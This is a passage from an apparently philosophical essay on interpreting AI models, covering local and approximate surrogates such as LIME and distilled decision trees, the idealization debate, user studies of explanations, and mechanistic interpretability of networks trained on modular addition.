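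Räz also raises a problem with giving laypeople a sketch of the expert's explanation. The sketch may mislead them if nobody tells them how it differs from the full version, but telling them may cause the same overload that the sketch was supposed to prevent. Räz suggests pairing the sketch with an expert who can point out the differences that matter for that person's purposes, but he admits that this takes far more resources than a single sketch for everyone.

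The patient's explanation, for example, mentions white tissue but not borderline scores, so a patient might assume that the rating was clear-cut. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines whether people notice when an explanation lacks information they want, or instead fill the gap with unfounded assumptions.

Another option is to change the user instead of the explanation. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* proposes teaching people new concepts, drawn from how the AI system represents things, before giving them an explanation that uses those concepts. If this works, the explanation becomes understandable without anyone producing a second one, so the teaching would not be interpretation as Erasmus and colleagues define it.

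### One explanation for everyone, or one for each user

Erasmus and colleagues prefer a user-relative definition partly because it lets a hospital keep a complex network. They suspect that people who call for explainable medical AI often want clinicians, patients and perhaps the general public to understand it at once. With an audience that mixed, simplicity may be the only workable stand-in for understandability.

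A demand on behalf of everyone at once differs from a user-relative one in the order of two words, "some" and "every":

- There is some explanation that every user understands.
- For every user, there is some explanation that this user understands.

An explanation that satisfies the first demand has to suit the least prepared user. A rough account of a complex network can be simple, so this demand rules out such networks only if the explanation must also be complete and exact, a condition Erasmus and colleagues do not spell out. The second demand is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A hospital could meet it by giving patients a comforting paragraph that they understand perfectly but that has little to do with the rating. So each explanation also has to answer the user's question and have a sound connection to the original.

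*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes XstrAI, a system built along these lines, in which several AI agents rewrite the same evidence about a single prediction for different audiences. The evidence is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. The developers check whether each text is faithful to those scores. They separately check whether it suits its readers, partly through a study with members of each audience. These two checks correspond closely to the definition's requirements that the new explanation be connected to the original and be more understandable.

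*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues against producing separate explanations for separate audiences. In its opening example, a developer and a regulator carefully read the same plot of feature contributions but disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. The paper proposes a single record of each decision that answers several legitimate questions, labels each answer and shows where the answers diverge. It calls this property "hospitality". *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar approach for software teams. Each audience gets its own view of the same stored evidence, and any change to the evidence prompts a review of the views that depend on it.

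The definition of interpretation relates each user's explanation to an original explanation of the same rating, but not to the other users' explanations. Suppose the engineer learns that the network is responding to haze from the new machine, while the radiologist's heat map highlights tissue that happens to lie where the haze is brightest. The radiologist accepts the rating, and the patient receives a letter about white tissue. Each of them may find their own explanation understandable, but only someone who compares the engineer's with the other two will notice that the rating may be wrong.

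## Replacing a network with a simpler model

An engineer can give the radiologist an explanation that is easier to understand than 11 million weights by explaining fewer of the network's outputs or by describing a simpler model with nearly the same outputs. Erasmus and colleagues call the first a local interpretation and the second an approximative one. These labels describe how the new explanation, E′, relates to the old one, E, whereas "total" and "partial" describe how many parts of E change.

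### Explaining fewer cases

Let D be the set of things that E explains, and D′ the set of things that E′ explains. E′ is local relative to E if and only if everything in D′ is also in D:

D′ ⊆ D

An explanation is local only in comparison with one that covers more, which is global relative to it. In an example from Erasmus and colleagues, Newton's law of gravitation, together with the masses and distances of the eight planets, explains all 28 forces between pairs of planets. A narrower law about the Earth's gravity explains only the seven forces between the Earth and the other planets. The general law entails the narrower one, but not the reverse.

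Their second example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, |*x*|, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. Two nodes are enough to do this. The first outputs *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same with −*x*, and the network adds the results. For positive inputs the second node outputs zero, so an engineer who only has to explain those inputs can replace the full explanation with *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is shorter and exactly true for all of them.

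Under this definition, a heat map of the mammogram is local relative to an account of all the network's ratings, but not relative to the deduction from weights and pixels, because both explain a single rating. If the radiologist finds the map easier to understand than the deduction, it must be because the map leaves out most of the calculation.

### A straight line in place of a curve

Suppose a network computes *x*², and a user wants to know how it behaves for inputs near 2. The line 4*x* − 4 has the same value and slope as *x*² at *x* = 2.

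| Input | Network: *x*² | Stand-in: 4*x* − 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 4.41 | 4.4 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The line makes it easy to see that, near 2, a small increase in the input raises the network's output by about four times as much. Engineers call a stand-in like this a surrogate model. The gap between the line's output and the network's is (*x* − 2)², so an input ten times as far from 2 has a gap a hundred times as large.

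To measure how well a surrogate *g* imitates a network *f*, Erasmus and colleagues suggest adding up the squared gaps over a range of inputs:

∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

For the line, the total is 0.000004 between 1.9 and 2.1 but 0.4 between 1 and 3, so the same surrogate can look excellent or poor depending on the range the engineer picks.

Räz (2024) explains in *ML interpretability* that lines are easy to understand because the same change in the input produces the same change in the output everywhere. Anyone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves at every other. This becomes a danger when the line is only a local surrogate, because someone given the formula 4*x* − 4 will naturally apply it at 3 or at 0 as well, and nothing in the formula shows where it stops being reliable.

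### How LIME works

The best-known method of this type is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain why a network gave an image a certain label, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
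3. It runs the network on every copy and records the score for the label.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It picks a small number of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the scores from whether those patches are visible.

The last step looks for the linear model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

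Here *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the network's score for it, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is the distance between the copy and the original. The engineer chooses σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance and therefore what counts as "local".

Suppose the mammogram network gives an image a score of 0.90 for "dense". The score falls to 0.40 with patch A greyed out, to 0.85 with patch B greyed out, and to 0.35 with both greyed out. The linear model 0.35 + 0.50*A* + 0.05*B*, where each letter is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if not, reproduces all four scores. Its coefficients show that patch A affects the score ten times as much as patch B. If the score with both patches hidden were 0.10 instead, no model of this form would fit all four scores, because the effect of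 hiding one patch would depend on whether the other was visible. LIME would then return the linear model with the closest overall fit.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how useful this can be with a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified about 94 per cent of the held-out test posts correctly, which gave no reason to suspect a problem. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

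The choice of patches limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches cannot explain that label, because the tint covers the whole photograph. For the same reason, LIME would be a poor tool for discovering that the density classifier responds to a faint haze covering every image from a new X-ray machine.

LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. This is awkward for the definition, on which interpretation always starts from an explanation. A patient who could only submit images and see scores could still run LIME, but would have no explanation E to start from or compare the result with. Under the definition, the patient would be constructing a first explanation, while an engineer who ran the same program with access to the weights would be interpreting an existing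 one.

### Restriction, then approximation

The short account of the |*x*| network met the subset condition exactly, but the line 4*x* − 4 does not. At *x* = 2.1, the network outputs 4.41, and E explains this fact. The line implies that the output is 4.4, which is false and so cannot be among the facts that E explains.

Local surrogates fit the definition better as the result of two interpretations, one after the other:

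| | Formula | Inputs covered | Relation to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | *x*² | all | – |
| E₁ | *x*² | 1.9 to 2.1 | restriction |
| E₂ | 4*x* − 4 | 1.9 to 2.1 | approximation |

The restriction meets the subset condition and keeps everything true, but E₁ is no easier to follow than E because the formula is the same. The approximation is easier to follow but no longer exactly true. For |*x*|, the restriction alone was enough because that network is very simple on half of its range. An image classifier may not be that simple on any range worth explaining.

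Erasmus and colleagues mostly describe LIME as a method that localises an explanation and then approximates the localised version. In one passage, though, they say that interpretation consists in showing that the new explanans is a restriction of the old one and that the new explanandum is included in the old one. This describes only the localising step, from E to E₁.

Making the explanandum coarser might avoid the second step. Suppose the network's user only needs to know whether the output is above 4. For positive inputs, *x*² and 4*x* − 4 are each above 4 exactly when *x* is above 2. The surrogate therefore gives the right answer for every positive input, even though nearly all its numbers are wrong. Ratings such as "dense" are coarse in this way, so a surrogate for the mammogram classifier could agree with it on every rating in some range and meet the subset condition there. But a surrogate's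 explanans would still be false, since the network in the first example, for instance, doesn't compute 4*x* − 4.

### From a network to a decision tree

A linear model cannot match a complicated network over its whole range, so engineers who want a global surrogate often use a decision tree. They train the tree to imitate the network, which is called distillation. In the simplest form of distillation, they feed inputs to the network, record its outputs and train the tree on the resulting pairs. They can produce as many pairs as they like because the network labels the inputs.

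*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) is an early and much-cited example. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some value. At each branching point of a soft tree, a filter computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, and a function turns that sum into a probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf, where a path ends, holds a fixed list of probabilities for the possible labels. The tree outputs the list from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

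Frosst and Hinton chose the depth of the tree in advance and then adjusted all its filters and leaves together. For the digits, the training targets combined the true labels with the predictions of a network that they had trained first. A network's predictions can carry more information than a label, for instance that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8. The trees did better with this help than without it:

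| Task | Depth | Tree without a network's help | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect 4 games | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Capital letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

These figures show how often each model was right. They also limit a surrogate's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network. If the tree is right on 96.76 per cent of the digits and the network on 99.21 per cent, the two must agree on between 95.97 and 97.55 per cent. For the letters, agreement can be no higher than 85.1 per cent, so the tree is wrong about what the networks did with at least one letter in seven.

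A tree of depth 8 has 255 branching points and 256 leaves, but an image passes through only eight branching points on its way to a leaf. To explain one classification, Frosst and Hinton list the eight filters on that path, each of which people can view as a picture. One filter near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s by checking for the strokes that would close the open side of a 3. Averaging over all the leaves would have made the digit tree slightly more accurate, but every explanation would have involved every filter in the tree.

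Frosst and Hinton recommend using the tree in place of the network once training is over. This avoids the fidelity problem, because the eight filters explain the decision that the tree itself made, but the tree is less accurate than the network. The fidelity problem arises when a hospital keeps the network and uses the tree only to explain it, which is the case Erasmus and colleagues have in mind.

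### Why better imitation needs a bigger tree

Erasmus and colleagues, citing Frosst and Hinton, write that distilling a useful network tends in practice to produce a very large tree. Frosst and Hinton don't report this, since they fixed the size of their trees. But there is a good mathematical reason to expect it, at least for ordinary trees.

As Räz explains, an ordinary decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one constant output for each. In the simplest piece of the |*x*| network, the output equals the input. For inputs from 0 to 1, a tree needs five regions, each 0.2 wide, to stay within 0.1 of the network, 50 to stay within 0.01, and 500 to stay within 0.001. If a network adds two such inputs, the tree needs 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 regions for the same levels of accuracy. A mammogram of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 50,000 inputs. Many of them will matter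 little, but a faithful tree can stay small only if the network ignores nearly all of them.

A user can still follow a single case through a large tree, because nine yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right region out of 500. Understanding the whole tree is harder, because the user can't infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. Räz concludes that only small trees are interpretable, and that trees become gradually less interpretable as they grow.

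Engineers can cap the size of the tree, but this reduces its fidelity to the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a faster way to turn a network into a tree, which uses the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. A faster algorithm still cannot make the tree smaller than the required fidelity allows.

### From approximation to isomorphism

Networks and trees are both universal approximators, meaning that a large enough one can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. Erasmus and colleagues argue that as the tree grows to match the network more closely, the user loses whatever understanding came from simplification. The only remaining advantage is that a tree is a different, perhaps more familiar, model. At that point, they say, we have "in a way" moved beyond approximation to interpretation by isomorphism.

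An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves the relations within them. Replacing a structure with an isomorphic one can make an explanation easier to understand. For example, Roman and decimal numerals stand for the same whole numbers, and every sum in one system has a counterpart in the other, but most people find it far easier to multiply 47 by 19 than XLVII by XIX.

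Even a close approximation isn't an isomorphism. The tree with 500 regions stays within 0.001 of the line, but its graph is a staircase. If the input rises by 0.0005, the network's output also rises by 0.0005, but the tree's output usually stays the same and otherwise jumps by 0.002. Adding regions makes the steps smaller but never removes them. Someone who used the tree to predict how small input changes affect the network's output would almost always be wrong.

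Even a perfect match in outputs would not be enough. The rule "if the number is negative, remove the minus sign" has the same outputs as the two-node network for |*x*|, but it doesn't involve two nodes or an addition. The two are isomorphic if only inputs and outputs have to match, but if the steps of the calculation have to match, one would have to show which step of the rule corresponds to which part of the network.

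Some networks can be translated exactly into a tree. When every node either passes a number on unchanged or outputs zero, the tree can test each node in turn to see whether it is active. After these tests, the rest of the network is a weighted sum, which the tree can store at the leaf. The |*x*| network becomes a tree with one test, whether *x* is positive, and two leaves, *x* and −*x*. This translation keeps the network's own steps, so it can more plausibly be called an isomorphism than any approximation can. However, a network with 20 such nodes can need more than a million leaves. Isomorphic interpretation is possible in such cases, but it doesn't meet the definition because nobody would find the result more understandable.

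The idea is more promising when the familiar form is as short as the original. Erasmus and colleagues mention several other models that could replace a network, including fuzzy systems, which let a statement be partly true, and nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a case by its resemblance to known ones. They treat these models, too, as isomorphic to networks because the models can approximate networks, so the same objection applies.

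### Can a false model explain?

Páez objected that an approximate surrogate fails Erasmus and colleagues' requirement that explanations be true. He relies on Cynthia Rudin, who holds that such explanations "must be wrong", since a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary.

This argument is too strong for local explanations. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* is perfectly faithful to the |*x*| network for positive inputs, but the network is still needed for negative ones. The argument also fails for a faithful tree with a million leaves, which would be no use to a hospital that wanted something simple to run. But most surrogates in use are approximations, and the objection holds for them.

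Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses a related complaint he calls the rationalization objection. Critics such as Boris Babic and colleagues have called surrogate explanations "fool's gold" that gives people a false impression of understanding. Fleisher reconstructs the argument as three premises: the surrogate computes a different function from the network, it is not perfectly faithful, and a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, because scientists constantly learn from models with both faults.

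His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law treats molecules as tiny elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another, but no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it corrects for molecules' size and attraction, but it is harder to use. Students who learn the simpler law still seem to understand something new about gases. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

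Fleisher lists three benefits of idealizations and finds each of them in LIME:

- They simplify. A linear model is something people could work through with pen and paper.
- They flag what makes no difference. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which signals that it hardly affects the result. Similarly, LIME greys out the patches that it treats as unimportant.
- They focus on one causal pattern among many. A model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that the long-term benefit of sharing stands out. LIME considers only small changes to the input, which are often the ones people can act on. A rejected loan applicant would rather hear about a small change in income than an enormous one.

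The comparison is weakest on the second point. In the gas law, zero means that the factor has little effect under known conditions. In LIME, a patch may get zero because the engineer capped the number of patches at ten and it ranked eleventh. Fleisher expects competent users to recognise a flagrant falsehood as an idealization, and physicists know that molecules attract one another, but a radiologist who sees a greyed-out patch may conclude that the network ignored it.

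Scientists have also tested the gas law for a long time and know where it is inaccurate. Fleisher admits that surrogate methods are often less well supported. LIME and SHAP, another popular method, can rank different features as the most important for the same output. He takes this as a reason to improve the methods, and concludes only that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from providing understanding. This is convincing, but whether a particular surrogate does so depends on how well someone has checked it against the network.

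Páez reaches a similar view through a different argument. He borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and holds that a surrogate is a tool that needs to resemble its target only in the respects that matter to the user. Anyone who can use the tool correctly has some understanding of the target. Unlike Erasmus and colleagues, Páez accepts surrogates that don't count as explanations, because he thinks the goal is understanding. If he is right, a surrogate can succeed in practice without being an interpretation in the sense defined here.

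One of his examples doesn't support him, though. He cites short lists of if-then rules that predict a patient's risk of stroke about as well as some more complex models. Their designers drew the rules from patient data, not from a network, so the lists don't imitate another model. They are better evidence for Rudin's view that a simple model is sometimes enough by itself.

Erasmus and colleagues could keep their requirement of truth by rewording the explanans. They could replace the false statement "The network computes 4*x* − 4" with the true statement that, for every input from 1.9 to 2.1, the network's output is within 0.01 of 4*x* − 4. Given an input of 2.1, it follows that the output lies between 4.39 and 4.41. The new explanandum is a range instead of an exact number, but nothing in the explanation is false. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends a comparable standard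 for scientific uses of AI called "bounded factivity", which means truth within openly stated limits.

The rewording requires someone to establish the limit. For *x*², we can do this with algebra. For an image classifier, LIME can only measure the error on the altered copies it has tried, so the result is an estimate, not a guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this estimate along with the explanation. A philosopher might also object that the reworded statement describes how the network behaves near 2 without saying why. This objection would be decisive on a mechanistic account, where an explanation must identify the parts responsible. It would matter less on Woodward's account, because the statement does tell users how the output would change if the input were slightly different.

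Oh also defends approximate explanations by comparing them with those of human experts, who often reconstruct their reasons after making a decision. People trust such experts because their decisions are reliable. But a doctor's good record doesn't show that the doctor accurately describes how they reached a diagnosis. Similarly, a network's accuracy is not evidence that a surrogate explains it correctly, so the surrogate has to be tested separately.

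### Do people understand more?

The definition also requires the new explanation to be more understandable than the old one. Erasmus and colleagues note Zachary Lipton's complaint that there is little evidence linear models and trees are easier to understand than networks. They reply by citing experiments in which they say short rule lists and linear models "fare well".

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could use different sets of if-then rules. The rules supposedly described what individual aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them, and the researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to use the rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or decide whether a change in circumstances would affect whether it was correct.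 The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied their length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. They measured speed, accuracy and how easy people found the rules to use.

New concepts impaired performance more than repeated terms did, in both settings and on all three tasks. In an earlier report on this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each additional concept added about 8 seconds to the response time in one setting and about 5 in the other. Naming a concept and defining it separately, rather than spelling it out wherever it occurred, added a further 15 and 12 seconds. Accuracy changed much less.

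These results suggest that a compact explanation full of defined terms may be harder to use than a longer one without them. They do not show that rules are easier than networks, because Lage and colleagues compared sets of rules only with one another, and none of those sets represented a network.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a real image classifier. "Saliency map" is another name for a heat map, which Erasmus and colleagues count as a local and approximate interpretation. The 64 participants predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each picture, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, some right and some wrong. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of the examples and half saw the network's numerical scores, making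 four groups that saw heat maps, scores, both or neither. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence.

Participants with heat maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14, on a yes-or-no question where guessing would get about half right. The maps helped people notice particular features that the network responded to, but hardly helped them predict what it would do next. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that researchers should look beyond explanations of single cases.

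Páez agrees and prefers global surrogates, but an experiment he cites in their favour only partly supports this preference. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Examples of how the advice would have differed under other conditions improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor but did not help them predict advice in new situations, which is the more important test by the what-if standard that Páez himself adopts.

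Simple models do better when they are the system itself rather than a surrogate for it. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study in which 1,250 laypeople estimated a model's output more accurately when it used two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. This is unsurprising, since the participants could calculate the output themselves. The study doesn't show how accurate their estimates would be if the visible weights belonged to a surrogate and the output came from a network.

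All these experiments date from 2021 or earlier and involved systems far simpler than the leading models of 2026. Such tests were uncommon even then. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated one popular family of explanations, and only 36 of the papers included a study with users. Asking users whether an explanation helped cannot replace these tests. In another experiment that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, people had to spot fake reviews with a program's help. Highlighting words in the reviews increased their trust in the program's predictions, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

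## Finding the algorithm inside a network

A surrogate model only has to imitate a network's outputs, so it may reach them in a different way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside the network and try to recover the procedure it has learned. When they succeed, they can replace a long list of weights with a short algorithm. This looks like a clear case of interpretation as Erasmus and colleagues define it.

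Beisbart and Räz would disagree with that description. They call the distinction between explainability and interpretability stipulative, and they argue that explaining a network cannot be trivial, because computer scientists work hard to do it. They also think the definition departs from common usage, since people who work on interpretability seem to start with a model whose behaviour they want to understand, not with an explanation. If they are right, the definition requires researchers to start with an explanation they usually don't have.

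### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. Freeborn's example of a network that first memorised sums and later learned a general rule used this kind of task. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely was a transformer with one layer and about 227,000 weights and biases. It took in two numbers and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

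They found that the network adds numbers by treating them as rotations. The method can be pictured as a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks and a hand that starts at 0. Each move turns the hand by *k* marks. To add *a* and *b*, the hand moves forward *a* times and then *b* times. To test whether *c* is the answer, it moves back *c* times. If *c* is right, the hand points at 0 again. For example, 7 passes the test for 100 + 20 because 120 moves forward and 7 back leave 113 moves, which make exactly *k* full turns.

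The network does this with cosines and sines, which give the position of the hand. If *w* is the angle of one move, 2π*k*/113, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of *wa* and of *wb*.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when the hand is back at 0.
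4. Do the same for several values of *k*, add up the results and choose the *c* with the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues call the values of *k* frequencies, and their network relied on five of them. For 100 + 20, the algorithm gives these scores to three of the possible answers:

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
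| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer, 7, would score only slightly higher than 15. Eight moves of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn, so 15 scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate 15 clearly from 7. The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, so its scores differ from these.

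### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues started with the weights. They took the table in which the network looks up each number and broke it down into waves using a Fourier transform, a standard procedure. An arbitrary table would contain some of all 56 possible frequencies, but this one contained substantial amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

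They then looked at the weights that turn the activity of the network's 512 middle nodes into scores. A cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies reproduced these weights with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. The cosines from step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Most of the middle nodes also fitted the explanation. For 433 of them, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency captured more than 85 per cent of the variation in their activity.

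Patterns like these could still be a by-product of some other procedure, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing all the others made it 70 per cent smaller. When they blocked the ten cosine and sine signals on their way to the scores, the error rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers an equal chance.

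The algorithm is a close but simplified description of what the network does. The other 79 middle nodes fit the formulas less well, and deleting part of the network's output improves its performance, so the network is also doing something besides the algorithm.

### Casting the algorithm as an interpretation

In the terms of the definition, the full trace of the calculation is the interpretandum (E) and the algorithm is the interpretans (E′):

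| | E | E′ |
|---|---|---|
| Explanans | 227,000 weights and biases, and the inputs 100 and 20 | five frequencies, the trigonometric identities, and the same inputs |
| Process | arithmetic through every node | rotation forward by 100 and 20, and back by each possible answer |
| Explanandum | the network answers 7 | the network answers 7 |

This is a partial interpretation because only the explanandum stays the same. It also answers part of the complaint. Nanda and colleagues had every weight before they began, so if a full trace counts as an explanation, they already had one for every answer the network gave. They found the algorithm by working on that explanation, because the waves they discovered were in the weights.

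The definition also explains why the researchers put effort into checking their algorithm. An algorithm that adds correctly is easy to write, and the method taught in school would give the same answers. The hard part was showing that these weights carry out this particular algorithm, which is the link between E and E′ that the definition requires. The result also passes a what-if test. Someone who knows the algorithm can predict something nobody could see from the list of weights, that deleting frequency 14 will harm the network and deleting frequency 15 will not.

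The fit is worse for the question that mainly interested Nanda and colleagues, which was why such networks suddenly become good at new sums long after they have memorised the old ones. Even a complete trace of the finished network doesn't explain that. They used the algorithm to measure how well the network would have done at each stage of training with only its five frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but the network's performance on new sums didn't suddenly improve until after about 9,400. The general procedure had therefore developed gradually, and the sudden improvement came as training removed the memorised answers.

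Nanda and colleagues used what they had learned about the finished network to answer a new question about its history, which is closer to explaining something for the first time. Erasmus and colleagues could name the complete record of training as the interpretandum here, but Nanda and colleagues did not simplify that record.

A later case fits the definition better. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their weights seemed to contain waves of every frequency, so researchers concluded that the procedure was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the problem to the use of waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of the same number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Described in waves that suit these exponents, the network needs only a few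 frequencies, and its procedure is again addition. People could then interpret the network, although its weights had not changed.

### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, answer the complaint differently. They hold that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call this the "ur-explanation" and define it as the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. For the addition network, this would presumably be the rotation algorithm or something close to it.

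This doesn't supply the missing interpretandum, because the ur-explanation is what researchers hope to end up with, and the definition needs something they start with. Erasmus and colleagues also treat an explanation as a text that someone can give, so on their view nothing hidden in the weights is an explanation until someone writes it down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi help them more when they say that researchers already know essentially everything about a network at its lowest level, where it multiplies matrices. They consider a description at that level an explanation, though not a very useful one.

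Their notion of explanatory faithfulness makes the link between E and E′ more precise. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations (the numbers its nodes output) at each layer. A table listing the correct answer to all 12,769 sums would be behaviourally faithful to the addition network, but it has no intermediate steps to match. The rotation algorithm does, and the values it predicts for the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the corresponding quantities inside the network.

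Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not a larger system in which the network is one part.
- It is ontic, so it refers to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails if there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it goes step by step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names real things but gives no steps.
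- It is falsifiable, so a test could show that it is wrong.

The rotation algorithm meets all four conditions, since deleting a frequency could have turned out to make no difference. But the full trace of the weights appears to meet them too, and it is perfectly faithful. So we can't use the four conditions to explain what Nanda and colleagues achieved by replacing the trace with the algorithm. To explain that, we have to refer to a person who understands the algorithm better than the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this elsewhere in their paper, where they say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals.

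Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider the possibility that a network relies on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. In that case, E would exist but E′ would not. They conjecture that humans can understand everything important in such systems, or at least most of it. They give no argument for this, but say that the whole field depends on the weaker version.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that research on explainable AI tends to divide a system into pieces and explain each separately, which leaves people without a functional understanding of the whole. They think safety requires this understanding, and that researchers should look for it as biologists do, by coordinating several methods of discovery. The rotation algorithm provides this understanding for the addition network, because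 the same four steps cover every pair of numbers. Large models have far more circuits, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and even their small network took a great deal of manual work. Many interpretations, each for one output, could all meet the definition and still not explain how the parts work together.

### When two interpretations are the same

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), published six months after Nanda and colleagues' paper, reported that some addition networks work differently. Both types of network place *a* and *b* on a circle. The "clock" adds the two angles, as in the algorithm above, whereas the "pizza" takes the midpoint of the two positions. The midpoint also carries information about the sum, because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. A single network can contain both procedures.

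In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. Each remainder defines a group of candidates, and the answer is the only number in both groups. A prime such as 113 doesn't divide into smaller factors, so the networks use approximate groups instead. Each node responds to a set of candidates that includes the right answer, and the network combines these sets into scores that make one candidate stand out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

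The addition network has at least two good interpretations, one in terms of rotations and the other in terms of overlapping groups. Both can be true because they leave out different details. Whether the clock and pizza algorithms have the same interpretation depends on how much detail the interpretation includes.

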